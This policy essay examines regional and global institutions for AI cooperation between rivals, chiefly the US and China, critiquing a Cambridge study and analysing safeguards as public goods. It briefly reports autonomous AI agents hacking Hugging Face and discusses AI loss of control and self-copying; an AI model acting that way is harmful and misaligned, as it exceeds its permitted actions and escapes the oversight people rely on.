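# Regional and global institutions for AI cooperation between rival states

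## What does AI cooperation between rival states involve, and who could organise it?

AI cooperation between rival states consists of agreements, joint research projects and emergency contacts through which governments try to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. Rival states compete for military or technological advantage and treat each other's progress in AI as a possible threat. The main case is the United States and China. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that these two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind.

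Rival states could organise AI cooperation through direct talks between two governments, regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the G20 forum of major economies, or the United Nations. How these options compare depends on what "cooperation" means, and officials use the word for both summit communiqués and joint laboratories.

### Three kinds of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Parties coordinate when they agree on common goals and pursue them separately, and collaborate when they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement in Seoul in 2024 on the responsible design and use of AI. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested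 a model jointly.

Setting rules is mostly coordination. Governments agree on principles, standards or definitions, and each applies them at home. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both the United States and China, has an "Artificial Intelligence Initiative" for 2026–2030. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes it as a commitment to secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems. ASEAN's February 2024 guide is more detailed, with seven principles that include transparency, security and accountability. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that these resemble the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. But the guide leaves every member's own law in force, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A government can sign such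 texts without changing much. A common definition of an "AI incident" would demand more, because governments would have to settle what they report and to whom.

In technical cooperation, scientists and engineers from both sides work on the same problem. The clearest example involving both the United States and China is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a British-led review of the evidence whose interim version appeared in May 2024. Thirty countries took part, and because the report reviewed existing research, nobody had to hand over a model. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two countries now plan to go slightly further by exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models.

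The risk of such work depends heavily on the topic. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas and judged shared protocols and verification research easier for rivals. Joint infrastructure and joint evaluations seemed harder to them. Verification research develops technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. An advantage of verification is that the parties can decide beforehand what the check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

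Crisis communication, the narrowest of the three, aims to get a message to the right official fast enough to prevent a misunderstanding. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) drew on a White House fact sheet, and China's state news agency confirmed the agreement within a day (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). It remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Officials must also answer when contacted. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

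### Why rivals cooperate, and why they hold back

One reason to cooperate is that accidents can cross borders. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out, within hours and with little evidence, whether a company had lost control of its software or the American government had ordered an attack. A wrong guess could do further damage. This is why Sun thinks the two sides can set up an incident channel before they have strategic trust, because they need only accept that they share vulnerabilities.

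Misuse by third parties is a second motive for cooperation. Criminals who use a technology across borders are a problem for both governments, and neither can deal with them alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite Sino-American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency as a precedent. Fear of escalation is an older motive, and it has already led to one understanding on AI, the November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

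The leader in a technology sometimes shares part of it with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. A Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A technique that reliably stopped an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval might meet the same two conditions. The second condition is harder to meet, because a method for controlling a model can reveal a lot about how its developers built it.

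Rival states also have a selfish motive for holding safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue such talks help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn as much about the United States, so both governments have reason to attend but also to say little.

A state that leads in AI may hold back from joint safety research for fear of helping its rival catch up, because some of this research also makes models more capable in general. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, made chatbots both safer and far more useful. Some projects would expose other secrets. To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid,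 researchers need to know where the grid is weak. A partner with bad intentions could also plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that the two sides build together.

Distrust makes all of these risks look larger. On September 8, 2026, less than three weeks before the two governments agreed on the incident channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. Distillation here means training one AI system on the output of another. China called the accusation groundless.

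Domestic politics also discourages cooperation. President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It concludes that competition has brought talks on global AI governance "to a standstill". That judgement still looks right for enforceable rules. The September agreement has made it outdated for crisis communication, because an incident channel requires no inspections and restricts no company.

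### Who could host it

Two features of an institution matter most here, its membership and its decision rule. The table sorts the main candidates by both.

| Institution | Members | Are the US and China both members? | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | Two states | Yes, in US–China talks | Both must agree |
| ASEAN | 11 states in Southeast Asia | Neither | Consultation and consensus |
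| African Union | 55 African states | Neither | Consensus; failing that, a two-thirds majority |
| APEC | 21 economies around the Pacific | Both | Consensus; decisions are not binding |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Consensus; declarations are not binding |
| United Nations | 193 states | Both | General Assembly: majority vote or consensus. Security Council: nine of fifteen votes, with a veto for five permanent members |

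Under consensus, any member can block a decision by objecting. This sometimes causes paralysis, but it does less harm where decisions are not binding. APEC's *How we work* presents voluntary cooperation and non-binding decisions as the way to keep very different economies working together. Calling members "economies" is part of the same approach, because it allows Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) to take part alongside China. APEC is regional only in a broad sense, since its members span the Pacific rim and include Russia, Chile, Canada and Papua New Guinea.

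The UN General Assembly can outvote a great power but cannot compel it to act. The Security Council can compel states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. In practice, UN negotiators often seek consensus on AI anyway, which Chatham House warns reduces texts to the lowest common denominator. Under the rules in the table, none of these institutions can bind the United States or China against its will. They can offer a meeting place, a text, some expertise, or a procedure that both governments find convenient.

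The G20 is neither a regional nor a universal body. Its members come from every inhabited continent and qualify by economic weight, and most states have no seat of their own. Its presidency rotates each year, and it has no permanent secretariat. Surveys of AI governance can obscure how it differs from other bodies. Chatham House, for example, lists the UN, the OECD, the EU, ASEAN and the G20 together as "supranational political bodies, multilateral institutions or regional forums" without saying which is which. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, is more exact and groups the G20 with the G7 and BRICS as informal organisations, which are loose coalitions of states without a founding treaty. Because the G20 is not regional, its successes and failures are not evidence for or against regional organisation.

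### Sanctions and export controls

Whichever institution hosts the cooperation, participants must still follow their own countries' laws, including sanctions and export controls. Sanctions restrict dealings with a named state, organisation or person. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to certain recipients. The two restrict different activities, although news reports often treat them as the same thing.

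When a state bans payments, banks refuse even transfers with a harmless purpose, so a joint project can no longer pay a partner's salaries or its share of a computing bill. The strictest American version, which the Treasury administers, also freezes the target's assets and forbids nearly all other dealings with it, including free services.

A ban on transferring technology applies whether an item is sold or given away, so a gift of a controlled chip counts as an export. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps the main list of controlled items, which covers some encryption software as well as hardware. An engineer who emails controlled technical data to a colleague abroad has also exported it, and American rules treat showing such data to a foreign citizen inside the United States in much the same way.

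A listing restricts dealings with a named organisation, and how much it restricts depends on the list. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on its Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei goods and technology covered by American export rules, but the listing did not by itself forbid anyone to pay Huawei or talk to its engineers. If the Treasury had put Huawei on its list of blocked persons, almost all dealings with the company would have been ruled out.

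Suppose an American university and a Chinese institute want to run the same safety test on the same open model. Under a payment ban, they could perhaps compare published results, but the university could not pay for the institute's computing time. Under a chip control, they could share the test's costs, but the university could not ship an advanced processor to China for it. If the Commerce Department listed the institute, the university would need a licence to send it controlled items, but the listing would not affect an unlisted university nearby.

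Researchers currently do much of this checking themselves. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics may have to check their collaborators' names against sanctions lists and their materials against the Commerce Department's list, and few of the available tools address the specifics of a given technology. The rules also keep changing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations the day after Trump and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen.

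### Two separate choices

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at that same APEC gathering, on November 19, 2026, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A week earlier, Trump's government had been working with China on the incident channel. These positions are consistent, since he could oppose making rules with the whole world and still accept crisis communication with one rival.

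The debate over regional and global institutions often merges the choice of members with the choice of task. The members could be two states, a region, the large economies or everyone. The task could be to write rules, work on a technical problem or keep a line open for emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) matches membership to the issue, with universal bodies for some tasks and narrow coalitions for others. A forum's name can also mislead about what is discussed there. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 inside their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So a claim that the G20 suits rivals better than the UN, or that a regional body suits them better than either, means little unless it specifies the task.

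## What is the case for regional institutions, and how strong is the evidence?

Supporters of regional institutions usually begin with the poor record of global talks. In April 2026 Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise, an American organisation that promotes business abroad, argued in Diplomatic Courier that years of multilateral negotiation had produced principles but little agreement on enforceable rules. She argued that regional bodies such as ASEAN already seemed better at building trust and lowering the cost of compliance. Her article is an opinion piece without data. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project, is the most ambitious attempt to supply data. It examines the AI documents of APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, although the G20 is not a regional body. Turobov, Coyle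 and Harding conclude that these forums have found a workable way to govern AI while Washington and Beijing compete.

### The argument step by step

Small groups find it easier to agree. A consensus decision needs the agreement of 11 governments in ASEAN and 193 in the UN General Assembly. Neighbours are also more likely to share problems. Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam all live with floods on the Mekong, so a model that predicts those floods would be useful to all four, and they don't need to negotiate over it with countries outside the region.

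But problems rarely fall entirely within one region (China controls the upper Mekong but is not in ASEAN), and neighbours can be very unequal. Singapore's regulators have built their own toolkit for testing AI systems. In Timor-Leste, only about a third of people used the internet in 2023, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, a 2026 survey by Kristina Fong of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Regional bodies can also be large; the African Union has 55 members.

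Turobov and colleagues emphasize putting joint projects before rules. They argue that governments that would never sign a common treaty on AI ethics can still build a flood-forecasting tool or a literacy course together, then write rules based on what they learn. One of their examples is Peru, where AI-equipped insect traps let the national weather service link pest outbreaks to the climate.

Their main historical evidence is COVID-19. Before 2020, the forums mostly wrote about AI's potential. During the pandemic, governments used it in hospitals and to exchange health information, and in 2023 and 2024 the African Union adopted an AI strategy and ASEAN set up a working group. The authors credit the pandemic for these new rules and institutions. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the timing at least as well, and generative AI was among the ASEAN group's first topics. The authors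 also expect trust built through cooperation on floods or literacy to carry over to more sensitive subjects, but they give no example of this happening.

The argument from local capacity is more convincing. About 117 million people in ASEAN work in micro-enterprises, more than formal companies employ. A law written for employers with legal departments does not help a street vendor whose access to a loan depends on a phone app. On this argument, governments in such economies may have to regulate the tool because there is no employer to regulate. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) draws a compatible lesson from a workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries. Where regulators are few, enforcing existing data protection and consumer rights laws may work better than creating new institutions. Negotiators could easily overlook both points in global talks dominated by rich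 countries.

Finally, a regional body can act while the great powers are deadlocked. Neither the United States nor China has a vote in ASEAN or the African Union, so neither can block a decision there. Under a policy called multi-alignment, ASEAN works with the United States, China and India without forming exclusive ties with any of them.

A great power can still apply pressure without a vote. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States which, Fulcrum reports, discourages preferential economic cooperation with any country that "jeopardises essential US interests". If Malaysia ignores this, American tariffs on its goods can return to 24%. The argument also does not apply to APEC or the G20, because both rivals are members. Where it does apply, neither rival is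 a party to what the region decides, which limits how much those decisions can help the rivals cooperate with each other.

### Functional equivalence: four answers to bias

Regional rules will differ, which could leave the world with a patchwork. The Cambridge answer is functional equivalence, the claim that different rules or tools can achieve the same regulatory result. If they can, governments can accept each other's systems without copying each other's laws.

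The paper's main example is bias. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on small loans, and the system turns down women more often than men with the same repayment record. The four forums' documents suggest four different remedies.

| Forum | What would happen in the bank's case | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | The bank tries the system in a regulatory sandbox, under a regulator's supervision, before general release | A 2023 report on best practices |
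| ASEAN | The bank puts safeguards in place so that the system does not worsen existing discrimination | The voluntary 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics |
| African Union | Governments work to close the social gaps behind the bias, such as women's poorer access to finance | The 2024 African Digital Compact, as a pledge |
| G20 | The developer trains the system on varied and representative data | A 2024 declaration by culture ministers |

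The paper concludes that the tools differ but "the safety outcome is the same", though it does not measure any outcome. One test would be to compare a bank under each approach by how often each bank's system refuses women and men with equal repayment records. If the gaps were equally small, the approaches would be equivalent for this purpose.

There are reasons to expect a different result. A sandbox can miss a bias that appears only after release. Representative data will not help if the bank later changes its approval cut-off in a way that hits women harder, and closing social gaps may take decades. A sensible government would probably want all four remedies at once, which suggests that they are complements. The remedies also differ in how binding they are. The study states that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of it, *Global majority is building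 international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), repeats the word, but the ASEAN text is a voluntary guide that uses "should".

Transparency is an even weaker example. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) contrasts APEC's reliance on human officials, ASEAN's notices to users, the African Union's demand for explanations that make sense locally, and the G20's shared principles. Turobov writes that all four produce decisions that the people affected can examine, contest and correct. But a notice that a bank used AI doesn't tell a rejected applicant why they were rejected or give them a way to appeal.

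None of this refutes the idea of functional equivalence, and the European Union already applies a version of it. Before the EU lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country, it decides whether that country's protection is "adequate". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical, contrary to Turobov and colleagues' criticism that the test in effect requires identical law. To check this, officials examine the foreign country's law, its regulators and the remedies open to individuals. Turobov and colleagues recommend that diplomats create a formal mechanism for AI rules as well, but until one exists, equivalence between the forums is a hypothesis.

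### What the researchers counted

The 2025 study covers 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model for the first round of labelling, then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand. They then drew a network linking each forum to the themes that come up at least eight times in its documents.

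Ten themes passed this threshold in all four forums:

- digital transformation
- the digital economy
- transformative AI
- gender equality
- policy development
- education and skills
- international cooperation
- work and labour
- climate and environmental policy
- AI strategy and policy

Five more topics passed in three forums: regional cooperation, data governance, economic development, cybersecurity and AI ethics. The paper infers from this overlap that the forums agree on which problems to solve and differ only on how to solve them.

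The counts support a much weaker conclusion. A theme needed only eight mentions to qualify. Even if every mention came from a different document, a theme could qualify by appearing in 8% of the African Union's documents or 11% of the G20's. In APEC, international cooperation qualified with at most 11 mentions, while regional cooperation had 53. Several of the ten themes, such as AI strategy and digital transformation, are also close to the subject by which the researchers chose the documents, so it is unsurprising that the documents mention them.

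The four forums are also not independent of one another. Seven ASEAN members and nine G20 countries belong to APEC, and the African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023. Officials also borrow from the same sources. The G20 took its 2019 AI principles from the OECD, and Fulcrum finds that most Southeast Asian frameworks draw on texts from the OECD, the EU, UNESCO and the American standards agency NIST. These shared texts could explain much of the convergence, although Turobov argues that it is durable because it comes from shared challenges rather than negotiation.

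The kind of document also matters. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) acknowledges that most of the 99 African Union documents are communiqués or broader digital policies. Apart from the Union's 2024 AI strategy, only a handful of directives deal with AI more specifically.

The project had earlier applied a similar method to global and Western bodies. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding covered 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 63 from the UN, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 363, about half, from the OECD. They found that the four organisations' approaches complement each other. The UN offers legitimacy and a focus on development, the WTO provides mechanisms for trade and technology transfer, the OECD contributes policy expertise, and NATO adds a security perspective. They proposed starting cooperation in the environment, health, education,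 agriculture and cybersecurity.

Turobov's 2026 synthesis combines the two collections, 1,041 documents in all. He counts nine bodies but names only eight. Across these bodies he again finds convergence, this time on accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection, security, and uses in health and climate policy.

This result weakens the regional case. If the UN and the OECD share the priorities of ASEAN and the African Union, those priorities give regional bodies no advantage. One chapter of the 2025 study is titled "Regional governance outperforms universal frameworks", but showing that would require comparing what governments and companies did after a regional agreement with what they did after a global one. The documents in the study show what officials chose to write about. That can help a diplomat pick a subject for a joint project, but it is not evidence of compliance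 or of safer AI.

Some of the supporting facts are also wrong or misleading. The study describes a "global majority" with 62% of world GDP that rejects a choice between the United States and China. The 62% is APEC's share, which includes the United States and China. These two produce over 40% of world output, so APEC's other 19 economies produce only about a fifth. The study also describes Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay as seven APEC economies, but only Chile, Mexico and Peru are members.

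To justify including the G20, they say that non-Western or Global South countries held its presidency in seven of the nine years from 2016 to 2024. Their list of seven wrongly includes South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, and omits Japan, which held it in 2019. The correct count is six, or seven if Japan is included. This small error matters less than the GDP figure, which makes a group of mostly middle-sized economies look like a counterweight to the two rivals.

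### The dispute over data

Turobov and colleagues report open disagreement over state control of data and its flow across borders, with the African Union and ASEAN on one side and the G20 and APEC on the other. The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework describes data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in, or passing through, its own internet infrastructure. G20 trade ministers declared in 2019 that the flow of data across borders raises productivity and innovation.

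They consider both positions rational. Countries with large technology companies gain when data moves across borders, while countries without such companies worry that foreign firms will take their data, train AI systems on it and sell the systems back to them.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to train a diagnostic system on X-rays from hospitals in Senegal. Under strict data sovereignty, the Senegalese government decides whether the images may leave the country, and can demand something in return, such as a local data centre. Free flow is incompatible with this because it lets the company copy the images without the government's permission, as long as the company meets agreed standards for privacy and security.

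The paper accepts that the two approaches cannot be merged into one framework, but still calls them functionally equivalent because each solves the problem its own members face. This is a different meaning of the term from the one applied to the remedies for bias, which were supposed to be equivalent because they led to the same result. The data rules lead to opposite results, and the paper counts them as equivalent because each suits its supporters, a standard that almost any two policies would meet.

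ASEAN may not belong on the sovereignty side. The evidence offered for placing it there is its support for language models in local languages and a remark in its magazine about "data poverty" in the Global South. Neither is a demand to keep data at home. ASEAN's roadmap for responsible AI (2025) includes plans for secure data-sharing platforms. If ASEAN were on the sovereignty side, the seven members that also belong to APEC would have to hold both positions at once.

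The paper's practical proposal does not depend on this classification. It is to create "data bridges", agreements to share particular data for a particular purpose, such as weather records for climate research or infection figures in a pandemic. Governments would keep control of all other data. Rival states could use the same approach, since they can agree to share rainfall data without agreeing on a theory of data ownership.

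### Who leads, and who enforces?

If forums have different strengths, they could divide the work. Under a proposed "lead-partner model", the forum with the most experience in a sector would develop the standards and the others would adapt them. The African Union and ASEAN would lead on agriculture, with APEC providing arrangements for digital trade and the G20 providing finance. APEC would lead on medical diagnosis, ASEAN would bring the diagnostic tools into wider use, and the African Union would adapt them for clinics with few resources. ASEAN would lead on cybersecurity.

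This could save a lot of duplicated effort, as 55 African governments would not each need to invent a test for diagnostic software. But the evidence for the choice of leaders is thin, because a good product does not show that a forum can regulate such products. The evidence for APEC on health is a hospital device that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with 96% accuracy. For agriculture, it is pig farms in Thailand that use AI and an African Union text on what drones could do for farmers.

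Masakhane, a network of African researchers outside these forums, is a better precedent. The OECD reports that it has produced open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages since 2018. Any government or company can reuse them. The group with the expertise did the work without a summit deciding who should lead.

Turobov and colleagues make the bolder claim that capacity-building, meaning training and technical help, is itself the way to enforce rules. They are answering critics who object that regional frameworks have no penalties. A penalty cannot make a government carry out safety checks if none of its staff know how to do them. Partners who work together notice when one of them falls behind, and citizens who understand AI can demand better. Examples of capacity-building include South Korea's help with Peru's AI strategies and an ASEAN programme that aims to teach AI literacy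 to more than five million young people, teachers and parents.

That last point is right, and many frameworks ignore it. But a government or company may also break a rule because following it is expensive or inconvenient. Training does not change this, and the paper includes no compliance figures to show that peer pressure does.

The best available figures come from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (2026). The Center, a think tank based in South Africa, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence up to September 2025. It counted a policy as implemented if there were signs of concrete action, such as a budget, a programme or an oversight body. African governments had implemented about 66% of their AI policies on labour and skills, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.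 The figures don't show that implementing labour and skills policies leads governments to implement ethics and sustainability policies, although it may be too early to tell.

The claim is weakest for the rival states themselves. The United States and China have engineers who can run almost any existing safety check, so if either country refuses one, a training programme will not change that decision.

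### Fragmentation and a race to the bottom

A second objection is that "pluralism" is a polite word for fragmentation. The authors answer that plural systems, unlike fragmented ones, can communicate by translating between their different languages. This describes what they hope for and leaves open who would do the translating.

Daniel Uribe Terán of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns in *The AI Race* (2025) that diverging rules, above all between the United States and the EU, already make things harder for developing countries. A small software firm in Ghana, for example, would find it harder than Google to study three sets of requirements because it has fewer lawyers.

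A regional body can plausibly reduce differences among its own members. Fulcrum describes Southeast Asian texts on AI ethics as quite consistent with one another, and expects a planned regional agreement on the digital economy to align working standards further. Whether a regional body also reduces differences between regions depends on a system of mutual recognition that nobody has built.

The remaining worry is a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies. Turobov and colleagues reply that forums compete to build skills and good governance, and that investors value both. Most of their evidence is the forums' own statements, such as the African Union's commitment to "Responsible and Ethical AI". Such statements are weak evidence, because a government that intended to undercut its neighbours would probably sign them too.

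Their conclusion may still be correct, for reasons they do not give. In December 2025 Vietnam passed the first dedicated AI law in Southeast Asia, although Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei had kept their frameworks voluntary. In the Global Center on AI Governance's index, a Global South country's policies covered an average of 4.7 responsible-AI topics in the second edition, up from 2.5 in the first. So far, governments are adding rules. But 78% of these policies in the Global South are not binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. A race to the bottom would be hard to observe now, because countries have few costly rules to repeal. It could begin once laws like Vietnam's start to cost companies money.

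Vietnam's law is also relevant to the claim that the EU's model has limited reach abroad. Vietnam took the idea of classifying AI systems by risk from the EU, but it cut the number of categories and also borrowed from South Korea and Japan. Thailand used the EU law as a template for its first draft, then spent a long time adapting it. So foreign models do spread, but in altered form. This supports the argument that rules should fit local conditions. It is weaker support for regional institutions, because national governments did the adapting.

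### Have governments carried out the regional plans?

ASEAN's main text on AI is its voluntary 2024 Guide. ISEAS (2024) describes it as practical advice for organisations that build or use AI commercially, not as a policy handbook for governments. The Guide does not cover military or dual-use applications. This limits its relevance to rival states, whose worst fears concern those uses.

ASEAN has mostly followed through on the institutional steps. In the Guide, ASEAN (2024) recommended a working group on AI governance, and Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) confirms that ASEAN set one up. A supplement on generative AI came out in 2025. The digital ministers adopted further commitments in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments* (2026).

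National uptake is patchier. Fulcrum counted six of ASEAN's then ten members as having some kind of AI strategy before the Guide appeared, so the Guide cannot explain those strategies. Of the other four, Brunei published its own guide in 2025 and named the ASEAN text as a key influence, which is the clearest sign that the Guide has affected a government's policy. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still working on national strategies. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, had no personal data law in force, so a company there that wanted to follow the Guide's privacy advice would have no national law to build on.

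The firmest obligations come from national governments. In March 2026 Vietnam issued an AI ethics framework that binds state agencies and public service providers, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026). The framework supports Vietnam's AI law. The National Bureau of Asian Research points out that ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws, so it would struggle to do the same for the region. Modern Diplomacy still wants the Philippines to push for binding rules, with particular attention to the least prepared members, though those members would find such rules hardest to carry out.

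In July 2024, the African Union adopted its *Continental AI Strategy* for 2025 to 2030. Under the strategy, member states aim to use AI's benefits, build capabilities, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate with one another. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is supposed to produce national strategies and institutions.

By April 2026 the OECD listed 17 African countries with a national AI strategy, or 16 without Lesotho, which it also listed as still drafting one. Either count is under a third of the African Union's members. Eight of these countries had adopted their strategies by 2023, before the continental strategy existed. Kenya, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire were among those that followed in 2025. The continental strategy or the general excitement about AI may have encouraged them.

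A strategy is also only a first step. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, scored 20 countries on 12 criteria, including funding, legal basis and monitoring. Over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with a budget, a law or a way to check progress. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest.

The Global Center on AI Governance found much the same in a larger sample. Its 39 African countries averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with about 35 worldwide, and only six beat the world average. Only 21% of the policies it found in Africa were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that fully binding law covered under 5% of the indicators in the same index. This figure is lower because it also counts the roughly 80% of indicators for which a country had no policy. The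 index's evidence stops in September 2025, so it covers only the strategy's first year or so, which is enough to show weak implementation but too soon to show that the strategy had failed.

Shortages of money and staff explain much of the gap. Officials at the Nairobi workshop described AI projects that lose their funding after the pilot stage, trained people who emigrate, and ministries that do not coordinate. Turobov also points to the nearly 600 million Africans without electricity. He reads the African Union's documents as a deliberate attempt to create capacity by announcing ambitions first, and concedes that those ambitions can exceed what institutions can deliver.

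Regional cooperation could help with some of these shortages. The OECD recommends it for shared computing facilities, common benchmarks and cross-border data, which few African countries can afford alone. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* treats regional frameworks as one layer among several. It argues that global governance is necessary but insufficient, and that regional plans need strong national institutions behind them. The evidence so far supports this view better than the claim that regional governance outperforms global governance.

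According to AlgeriaTech, the African Union will review its strategy in 2027. Counting new national strategies would show little about that strategy's effect, because governments were already writing them before 2024. It would be more informative to look for governments that changed a policy because of the African Union's strategy, as Brunei did with the ASEAN Guide, and check whether anyone enforced the new policy.

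## Which problems need a global institution?

Regional bodies suit problems that neighbours share, such as floods on the Mekong, but many AI failures would not stay within one region. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, discusses the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. It warns that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

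A company that disliked one region's testing rules could also train its next model in another, though few places today have data centres with enough chips and electricity. A finished model is far easier to move, because it is a set of files. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems, but that governments cannot easily keep access to many models within their borders.

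A regional pact may also leave out the states that matter most, as an African Union agreement would leave out the United States and China. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposed treaty, tries to address this by starting with a core group of states, which would ban AI that poses an extreme risk until adequate safety measures exist. The ban should eventually apply to every country, because one country outside it could endanger the rest.

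These arguments apply to some tasks much more than to others. If Kenya stops its banks from discriminating against women, Kenyan women benefit whether or not Peru does the same. But banning a dangerous model does little to protect Kenyans if anyone can still download it from a foreign website.

### Three ways to combine national efforts

Economists use the theory of public goods to explain this difference. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. One example is a published method for testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Countries tend to contribute too little to such goods because they can benefit from what others provide.

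The harm from a missing contributor depends on how contributions combine. With an additive good, the result depends on their sum. Reports of AI incidents are roughly additive, since each one gives researchers more evidence and a country that doesn't report withholds only its own. But some reports are more useful than others, and one from a company with a leading model may reveal more than a hundred from small banks.

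With a weakest-link good, everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution. Safeguards against deliberate misuse come close to this. Suppose terrorists want help with a biological weapon and have access to five equally capable models. If four refuse and the fifth helps, the refusals achieve very little. The same applies to theft if a company stores copies of a model in several countries, because a thief needs to break into only one data centre.

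A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to stop an AI agent from copying itself to other computers, nobody else needs to invent one.

Suppose three regions have safeguards that score 9, 9 and 2 on an invented scale. The table compares ways to improve them.

| Change | Levels | Total (additive) | Lowest (weakest-link) | Highest (best-shot) |
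|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 9, 2 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| The first region adds 1 | 10, 9, 2 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| The first two regions agree to add 1 each | 10, 10, 2 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| The third region adds 1 | 9, 9, 3 | 21 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose three regions have safeguards rated 9, 9 and 2. If the first region goes from 9 to 10, the total rises from 20 to 21 but the weakest link stays at 2. A pact between the two strong regions would also leave the weakest link at 2. If protection depends on the weakest link, the first region would protect itself better by spending its money on the third region's safeguards than on its own.

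Whether the lowest score or the total matters more depends on the danger. Someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the region with the weakest safeguards, so the lowest score matters most for misuse. Accidents can happen in any region, so the total is the better guide if the regions run similar systems and each extra point prevents the same number of accidents. In that case, the first region's improvement is worth as much as the third's.

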